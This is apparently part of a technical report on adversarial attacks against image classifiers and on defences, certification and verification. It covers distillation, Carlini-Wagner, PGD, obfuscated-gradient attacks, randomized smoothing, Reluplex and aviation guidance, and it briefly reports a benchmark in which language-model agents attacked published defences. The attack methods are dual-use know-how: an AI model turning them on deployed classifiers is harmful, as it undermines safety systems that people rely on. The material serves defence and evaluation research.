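Someone who wants to fool a classifier will usually find out how it is protected and choose an attack accordingly. Computer security researchers assume this, but researchers on image classifiers took several years to build it into their experiments. At first they mostly tested new defences against already published attacks. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, often succeeded where the published attacks had failed.

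### Defensive distillation

Papernot's group built one of the early attacks and then proposed a defence in the same year. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) gave security reasons throughout. They wrote that an attacker might crash a driverless car, get illegal content past a filter, defeat a biometric lock, or alter the digits on a cheque so that a bank's computer reads a larger sum. One of the five researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory.

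The defence adapts distillation, a method for compressing a large network into a small one that can run on a phone. The large network labels each training image with probabilities, such as 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one", and the small network learns from these soft labels. In defensive distillation both networks are the same size, and the softmax step contains an extra constant T, the temperature:

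probability of label i = e^(score of i / T) ÷ sum over all labels j of e^(score of j / T).

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The example in the first section had scores of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. These give probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and almost zero when T is 1, but 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32 when T is 100. Both networks train at a high temperature, and the second then classifies new images with T set back to 1.

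Papernot and colleagues expected defensive distillation to smooth the network, so that a small change in the image would cause only a small change in the output. Tests with their own attack, which alters a few pixels a lot, seemed to confirm this. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients that an attacker follows shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

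### The Carlini and Wagner attack

A tiny gradient can mean that the network has become less sensitive to small changes in its input, or only that the attacker's calculation has stopped working. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that defensive distillation had mainly disrupted the calculation.

A network trained at a temperature of 100 has to learn scores about 100 times as large as usual to give a confident answer. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the scores for each image and got an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, softmax no longer divides the scores by 100. If the top score would lead by 5 points in an ordinary network, it leads by about 500 in the distilled one, and the runner-up's probability is roughly e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. A computer that uses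 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that relies on it can't tell which way to change the image, although an image with a different label may be as close as before.

Dividing the scores by the temperature again made the optimisation attack of 2013 work once more. The fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

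Their own attack works on the scores before softmax. To make a network give image x the label t, a program looks for the change δ that

minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ), with every pixel between 0 and 1,

where

f(x′) = the larger of (highest score among the other labels − score of t) and −κ.

With κ set to zero, f is positive while another label scores higher than t, and zero otherwise. If t has a score of 2 and its best rival has 5, f is 3, and the program reduces the gap. Once t is ahead, only the first term matters, so the program just makes the change smaller. With a larger κ, the program keeps raising t's score relative to its rivals until t leads by κ points. The program tries different values of c to find the smallest that works.

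Carlini and Wagner chose this f after comparing seven candidates. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which earlier researchers had most often recommended. It needed changes about three times as large as the best candidate did. They also built versions of the attack for the L0 and L-infinity norms. All three versions made the network give the chosen wrong label for every test image, on both ordinary and distilled networks. The table shows the average change needed when the program chose the wrong label at random.

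| Data and measure | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, L2 distance | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, number of pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost nothing. That slightly understates its effect in the last row, where the distance nearly doubled. But an L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each brightness value by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

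They also repeated the original work's test of temperature, in which the attack's success rate had fallen from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Against the new attack, temperature did not affect the distance between the original and adversarial images. They then broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial digits on an undefended network, with κ set to 40 so that it misclassified them with high confidence, and the digits also fooled the distilled network. They advised designers of new defences to test them against both a strong direct attack and a transfer attack with high-confidence examples.

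### Training against the worst allowed change

Beating a list of known attacks gives no assurance about the next one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore began with a definition of success and looked for a training method to fit it. They wanted to

minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of [the maximum over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y)].

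This is the adversarial training problem from the first section, written as a minimax formula. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes within an L-infinity budget. If the value is close to zero, no allowed change fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses to search for one.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

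next x = clip(current x + α × sign(gradient of the loss at the current x)).

The clipping brings every pixel back within ε of its original value. For CIFAR-10, ε was 8 brightness levels, and training used seven steps of 2 levels each, starting from a random point within that limit. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the random start moves it to 103. Three upward steps would take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the clipping would reduce 109 to 108.

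The approximation is useful only if PGD comes close to the true maximum. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and that a network trained against PGD would resist all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, which also offers security only against attackers with limited computing power.

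The results depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in training, and also on the size of the network. Networks trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method and a large perturbation budget learned to handle that method's examples but had no resistance to PGD. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks assigned every image the same label, while wider networks learned to resist the attack.

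The table gives the original results from 2017, which are now of historical interest.

| Test | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |
| Strongest white-box PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of the same design classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, so the protection lowered ordinary accuracy by about 8 points. On MNIST, the protection broke down when attackers could make changes slightly larger than those used in training. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", published their networks and invited others to attack them.

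The paper gives both practical and scientific reasons for studying adversarial examples. It opens with driverless cars, face recognition and malware detection, and its second paragraph adds that the errors show that networks don't learn the underlying concepts robustly.

### Defences that hide the gradient

By 2018, designers of defences routinely tested them against attacks with many gradient steps, and some reported excellent results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defenders claimed that all nine could withstand a white-box attacker, but none of the defences came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design stops the gradient from guiding an attack. The researchers then defeated six of the seven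 completely and one partly with new attacks that stayed within the defenders' own perturbation limits.

Thermometer encoding shows how a defence can hide the gradient without fixing the error. Its inventors accepted Goodfellow's explanation that networks are too linear, and tried to break the linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, digit number k is 1 if the pixel exceeds k/10, so a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code stays the same if the pixel rises to 0.69, but at 0.71 the seventh digit becomes 1. Because the code is constant between thresholds and jumps at each one, its gradient is either zero or undefined, and gives an attacker no useful information. But small changes can still push many pixels across a threshold, and the network may still mislabel the image as a result.

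Athalye and colleagues ran each image forward through the real staircase. When they calculated the gradient, they replaced it with a ramp:

min(max(pixel − k/10, 0), 1).

The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but point in a useful direction, and over many steps the attack succeeds. This method is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attack on JPEG compression, another of the defences, used an even cruder substitute. Since the compressed picture looks almost like the original, the attack calculated the gradient as if the compression did nothing.

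Other defences made a random change to each picture before classifying it. One resized the picture and padded its edges at random, and its inventors thought that an attack that considered every possible pattern of resizing and padding would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences by averaging the gradient over a sample of the random changes. They used expectation over transformation, the same method that produced the turtle a classifier labelled a rifle.

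| Defence | Images | Robust accuracy reported by the defenders | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws a picture as a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| JPEG compression and similar processing, best version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

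In the second row, the defence did worse than adversarial training alone, which still classifies almost half the images correctly at the same budget. The designers had trained the network against their own weak attack, so its training had not included a strong one.

The problem was visible in the designers' own results. Adversarial examples borrowed from another network reduced this model's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the model reduced it only to 80%, even though an attacker who knows more should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues listed other warning signs: a single large step works better than many small ones, random guessing finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, or the attack still fails when it can change the image by any amount.

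One of the seven papers described a way to detect adversarial examples, but its authors did not intend it as a defence. Another of the seven, Defense-GAN, was only partly broken, with the attack succeeding 45% of the time on MNIST. The other two of the nine defences used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for either, and measured 47% accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

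### A different test for each reason

In 2019 Carlini, Athalye and others who had built attacks wrote the guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with Mądry, Papernot, Goodfellow and others who had built defences. It lists the three motives for defence research given in the first section of this report: real attackers, worst-case reliability, and the gap between machines and people. Carlini and colleagues point out that how a defence is tested should depend on the motive for building it.

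If the reason for studying adversarial examples is security, the threat model has to describe a plausible attacker, and the defender has to weigh the protection against the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs. Suppose that one picture in a thousand is an attack, and that a defence raises accuracy on attacked pictures from 0 to 50% but lowers it on the others from 95% to 87%. Over 100,000 pictures, the defence prevents 50 successful attacks and causes about 8,000 new mistakes. It is worth using only if a successful attack does at least 160 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake.

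Someone who cares about reliability needs to test a classifier on the full range of image changes that could cause errors in use. For a car's camera, these would include rotation, shifts, blur and noise, as well as small changes to each pixel.

A researcher comparing machines with people needs to alter pictures in ways that don't change people's answers, and should ideally collect answers from real people who have seen the altered pictures. The researcher need not consider whether anyone would profit from a classifier's errors. But a defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures is a serious problem for this comparison, since people are both accurate and robust.

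Carlini and colleagues ask every researcher to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who adapts to the defence, because all three purposes require an estimate of the greatest possible weakness. A rule from computer security therefore became the standard of evidence even for scientists with no interest in security.

The guide turns this into practical checks. If doubling the number of attack steps produces more errors, the attack stopped too early. When the attack is allowed to change the image enough, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. An attack without gradients should do worse than one that uses them. Attackers should also stay within the limits a defence claims. If it claims to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, a larger change doesn't refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to publish their code, noting that rebuilding the defences for the ICLR study took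 five times as long as testing them.

They warn against treating the list as a test to pass. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest known defences, including that of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy all of them. Proofs of robustness would be better evidence than any list of failed attacks, but at the time they covered only small changes to an image.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

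The advice changed how researchers tested defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. The designers had already tested most of these with adaptive attacks, but better attacks greatly reduced the claimed accuracy of all thirteen.

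One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to hide the gradient. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps up and down, and an attacker can't use the slope at one point to predict the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which gives the general slope of the area. The designers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the version with adversarial training, but 100 steps of the new attack reduced it to 0.16%. Here too, adversarial training alone would have done far better.

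Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to a picture and measuring how much the classifier's scores changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from a different class. The detector caught at most 17% of the resulting images, and none once the researchers also accounted for the noise.

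A third defence used so much randomness that it had a 5% to 10% chance of misclassifying an unaltered picture each time. An attacker could keep sending the same picture until the defence made an error. At 5% per attempt, 14 attempts give about an even chance of at least one error.

None of this required new techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, and in most cases they had made the attack more complicated than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the thirteen teams of designers before publication. Twelve teams replied, and all of them agreed that the attacks worked.

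The thirteen-out-of-thirteen result can't be used to estimate how many defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose cases that illustrate different ideas and took only one from each family. However, they did not drop any case after seeing the result. They also allow that some of the techniques might help if someone tested them properly. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits such testing rules with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that attract attention, though this is a judgement and not a count.

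### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate an adaptive attack, because each defence needs its own. A month later, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs automatically on any classifier. Many defenders had chosen bad settings for standard attacks and then reported that the attacks had failed. AutoAttack addresses this more modest problem by leaving no settings to choose.

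AutoAttack combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss. The other uses the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100, as defensive distillation in effect did, leaves that ratio unchanged. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and needs no gradient, so it can expose a defence that hides its gradients.

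An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose two of the attacks each fool 50 of 100 images, with 30 images in common. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they fool 70 images, so robust accuracy is at most 30%.

*RobustBench* (2020) based a public ranking of defences on AutoAttack. The ranking fixes the data, the norm and the budget so that the figures for different defences are comparable, whereas DARPA's tests begin with a scenario. By 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 models and listed two figures for each: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best accuracy estimate known from any attack. The second figure matters because a fixed test can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find. For the same reason, RobustBench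 accepts only fairly conventional networks and excludes, for instance, those that give random answers.

A shared test also has a drawback for research motivated by security, because anyone who wants to rank highly has to work on the test's norm and budget, whether or not any attacker would keep to them.

### How far robust accuracy has risen

Under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies about 44% of attacked images correctly, a little below the figure they reported. The best network in Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) classified about 74% correctly at the same budget, and about 94% of unaltered images. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the leading networks of 2023 and 2024 classified roughly 60% of attacked images and a little under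 80% of unaltered ones correctly. Later networks may score somewhat higher.

RobustBench lists only robust models, so *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary networks for comparison. It finds that recent robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones did but still fall well short, especially on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 100 classes instead of ten.

Whether 74% is good enough depends on the reason for wanting it. It is a clear advance over 44% for a scientist, but not much protection for someone facing an attacker who needs only one success and can choose among ten pictures. If the results were independent, the chance that all ten pictures would resist would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%.

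To see how much further the same approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the amount of training data, and the quality of the artificial images added to it. These laws helped them design a network that beat the previous record by about 3 points with less computation. But the laws predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even for far larger networks.

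They then showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small experiment, they estimated that people's accuracy would also level off near 90%. The attack had changed some of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and a change of 8 brightness levels per value can sometimes remove the few details that distinguish a cat from a dog. The usual budget is meant to exclude changes that alter what a picture shows, but it allows some of them. A network that scored 100% on this test would therefore give some answers that people consider wrong.

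### AI systems as attackers

If each defence needs its own attack, testing depends on a few experts having the time to do it. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped to measure whether language models could do some of the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems the code of published defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples that defeat those defences. They argued that this is a better measure than most security benchmarks because researchers actually do this task, so a system that could do it would be immediately useful to them.

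Their best agent, a language model working with tools over many steps, broke 75% of the defences that resembled homework exercises but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The system that did better on the exercises did worse on the real defences, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on the code that researchers publish. These results date from early 2025, and AI systems have become much better at programming since then, so the figures probably understate what current systems can do.

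## Proofs of robustness, aircraft certification and law

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. Cryptographers and safety engineers are used to asking for stronger evidence, and some machine-learning researchers began asking for it too after better attacks had broken so many defences. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes formal guarantees as an attempt to escape a "cat-and-mouse game" between defenders and attackers.

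Aircraft engineers had met the same problem in ordinary testing, without any attacker. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) discusses a collision-avoidance system that engineers had tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the system had never failed in those tests, engineers could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 2 in a million, but only for encounters like the simulated ones. A neural network accepts a continuous range of inputs, and a fault could lie in a region that the simulations never covered.

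### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The system, ACAS Xu, tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn away from another aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Two of the Reluplex researchers had helped develop a replacement for the table, which by 2017 consisted of 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

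Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advice determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

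Engineers can write what an aircraft collision-avoidance network should do as a set of inequalities. For example, if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network should answer "strong right". The Reluplex algorithm searches for an input that meets this condition but produces a different answer, and it either finds one or proves that none exists.

What makes this hard is a simple function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

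ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units. If we knew whether each unit's input was positive or negative, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could answer the question. But 300 units with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex avoids most of these cases by postponing them. It represents each unit by two variables, the value before the ReLU and the value after it, and at first doesn't require the second to equal the ReLU of the first. It then repeats the following steps.

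1. The simplex method looks for values that satisfy all the linear conditions.
2. If some unit's two variables don't match, the program changes one of them to fit the other, then repairs any linear condition that this has upset.
3. If the program has had to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem in two and tries the positive and negative cases separately.

As it runs, the program narrows the range of each variable. Once it has shown that a unit's input must be positive, it doesn't need to split that unit. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the units, they didn't need to split the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so some networks will be too hard for any known method.

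The table shows some of the properties that they checked.

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead, first version: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
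| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also turned up in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the property had not allowed for this.

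Katz and colleagues also tested robustness to small changes in five arbitrary inputs, measured by the L-infinity norm. Near one input, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. For another, Reluplex took 6 seconds to rule out adversarial examples within 0.01 and about four hours to rule them out within 0.1.

The program that produces these proofs rounds its numbers, as most numerical software does, and Katz and colleagues concede that their checks on the rounding error do not guarantee a correct answer. A grant from Intel partly paid for the work, and in their acknowledgements the researchers thank Neal Suchy of the US Federal Aviation Administration for his comments. This is evidence that they had contact with the regulator, but not that it paid for the research or accepted the proofs.

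### From sensor readings to pictures

The ACAS Xu networks take sensor measurements as input, not images, so the Reluplex proofs don't apply directly to image classifiers. A modest colour photograph has 150,528 values where ACAS Xu has five, but the larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to state the property to be proved for images. An engineer can define "near and approaching from the left" with a few inequalities, and one proof covers every encounter in that region. No such list of inequalities on pixel values picks out all the pictures that contain a stop sign.

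Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues make this point themselves in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). They write that a classifier should ideally match human perception, which isn't a formal specification. They settled for checking that the label never changes within a region around one picture where a person would see the same thing. Almost all later work on images does the same. The resulting guarantee applies to that one picture, and a car's camera will never take exactly the same picture again.

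The Oxford group had self-driving cars in mind, and a British government research grant for mobile autonomy supported the work. They wanted to cover scratches, bad camera angles and changes of lighting as well as arbitrary noise. Their method relies on pixels taking whole-number values, so that the region around a picture contains a finite number of pictures. A program could in principle try them all, but there are far too many in practice. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture may move by only one level up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possibilities.

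Their tool, DLV, therefore works mostly inside the network. It selects the values in a hidden layer that lie furthest from the layer's average, changes them in fixed steps, and checks whether the label changes. It then continues in the next layer with finer steps. In a small demonstration, the network classified points as above or below a curve. Checking nine points in the input region missed a change of label that was found by taking steps in the first hidden layer.

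On a network for MNIST digits, DLV could declare images safe when it could change up to 40 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. When it could change up to 100, it found changes that caused a wrong label for most images. It also found a change that made a network label a German stop sign as a 30 speed limit, after about 20 minutes of searching. The largest network tested was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights. DLV made it label one picture of a street sign "bird house", and reported another as safe for changes to 20,000 values in the second layer.

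*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, credits the method with scaling to networks of more than a hundred million parameters. The network was that large, but the last result involved only 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in that layer, or about 0.6%. The guarantee also assumes that no change of label goes undetected between one step and the next, and Huang and colleagues admit that it is impractical to compute steps small enough to ensure this. Katz and colleagues rightly criticised the method for this gap, since Reluplex covers the points in between. Huang and colleagues answered, also correctly, that Reluplex had handled 300 ReLU units, while their own MNIST network had 630,016.

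### Limits that a program can calculate quickly

Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which always give the right answer if they finish, from conservative ones, which either prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget or reach no conclusion. Most later verifiers are conservative. They can handle larger networks than exact methods can, but they may fail to prove that a safe picture is safe.

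A tiny network from the Reluplex paper is enough to show how this works. It has one input x and two ReLU units,

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x),

and its output is y = a + b. (Katz and colleagues say that the output always equals the input. That is true only if x isn't negative. In general the output is the size of x without its sign.) Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 1, and that we want to prove that y never reaches 1.5.

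The quickest method, interval bound propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is 1, because a and b depend on the same x and can't both be large, but the method bounds each one separately.

A convex relaxation remembers some of this by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then

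max(0, z) ≤ u × (z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the claim. Splitting the problem by the sign of x would also have worked. If x is positive, b is zero and y is at most 1, and the same reasoning covers negative x.

For an image classifier, x becomes the whole picture, with every pixel free to vary within the budget, and y becomes a rival label's score minus the correct label's score. If the upper limit on y is below zero for every rival, no allowed change can alter the label. In a deep network, however, each straight line leaves a gap, and the gaps build up from layer to layer. The early layer-by-layer limits that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet had the same problem and were much cruder. Researchers therefore train networks to keep the limits tight, but these networks usually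 classify ordinary pictures less accurately.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing uses only a network's outputs, so it works with any classifier, called the base classifier. It labels a picture by making many copies, adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, and returning the label that the base classifier gives most often. Two groups had proved guarantees for this procedure before Cohen and colleagues studied it, but those guarantees were weaker than they could have been.

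The argument is easiest with two labels, "cat" and "dog". Suppose that the base classifier answers "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies, and that an attacker then moves the picture by δ. How far the share of "cat" answers can fall depends on the base classifier. We know only p, so we have to consider the worst classifier possible. Cohen and colleagues show that it has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" on one side and "dog" on the other.

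Only the noise along the direction of δ matters for such a classifier, and it follows an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ(t) be the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary must then be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original picture. After the attacker moves the picture straight towards it, the share of "cat" answers is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for a real network whatever its design. With more than two labels, if the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the certified radius is

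R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the top class has a probability of 0.99, and the runner-up has the remaining 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

An L2 radius of 1.16 is small. If a change of that size is spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel value changes by less than one brightness level out of 255. This certificate does not cover the faint grain or the white square from the first section, because both are about ten times too large.

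Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all come out as "cat", we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 with the same noise. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong. Raising the radius to 1.9 would take 100,000 copies, all classified as "cat", and each copy requires another run of the network.

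Here are the original ImageNet results from 2019. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

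More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the picture. Even so, no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures at the time. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by using a ready-made image generator to remove the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. Progress was slower for the L-infinity norm. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, certified accuracy in the early 2020s was around 40%, while the best network of 2024 reached 74% against actual attacks.

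### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

Developers of verifiers have competed every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN combines the two ideas from the small example. It uses a graphics processor to calculate straight-line limits, tightens them as far as it can, and splits cases where they remain too loose.

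The ACAS Xu networks still account for 186 of the problems, and each tool gets 116 seconds per problem. In 2017, Reluplex needed more than two and a half hours per network for the first property in the table above. The organisers now expect tools to be much faster, though the time limit doesn't show how many problems the tools solved. Later work also builds on Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, uses its method for convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

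The image problems show that verification is still far from handling the classifiers people use. They include a full-size VGG16, with changes that range from a single pixel to the whole picture. But the vision transformers, small versions of an architecture now common in image recognition, have only two or three layers and correctly label about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. The allowed change for them is 1/255, or one brightness level. The traffic-sign problems use three specially simplified networks and nine photographs in total. Another set tests whether a label survives a camera movement, which is closer to what a robot meets in use, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

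Some researchers have found a way around the missing specification. One set of problems joins a perception network to an image generator that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. The inputs are now five numbers (the distance and four that control the surroundings), so an engineer can again state a meaningful property, namely that the network's distance estimate should match the requested distance. A similar set concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. These proofs cover whole ranges of scenes, provided that the generator can draw everything a real camera might see, which no verifier can check.

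The organisers also have to check the verifiers, so some problems have answers known in advance, or hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. These are meant to expose tools that report false proofs. Earlier rules tolerated small numerical errors, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter about this, though Ladner and colleagues say that borderline cases still depend on how a computer rounds.

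### Aviation guidance

One competition problem comes from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, which explains that new machine-learning products need approval from certification authorities. Its networks, whose inputs are again measurements, estimate how long a mechanical part will last. The properties to be checked include robustness when between 2 and 16 sensor readings change by 5% to 40%, and monotonicity, meaning that the estimate moves in a consistent direction as a reading rises. This problem is the clearest sign in the competition that industry wants proofs for certification.

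Europe's aviation authority, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has published a concept paper on machine learning, covering systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with them (Level 2). The paper adds steps for the data and the training to the usual process for approving aircraft software, in which engineers trace each requirement to a test. EASA calls the new process W-shaped learning assurance because its diagram looks like a W. The applicant has to show that the trained model is stable, meaning that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output, and that it remains robust in adverse conditions.

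The guidance does not prescribe a norm, a budget or a verifier. EASA acknowledges areas where "further research is necessary to identify efficient and practicable means of compliance", and started the MLEAP project to recommend methods. A small-norm certificate could support the claim of stability around the pictures the applicant has checked. It would provide little evidence of stability in adverse conditions, because rain on the lens or low sun over a runway changes a picture by far more than any radius in this section.

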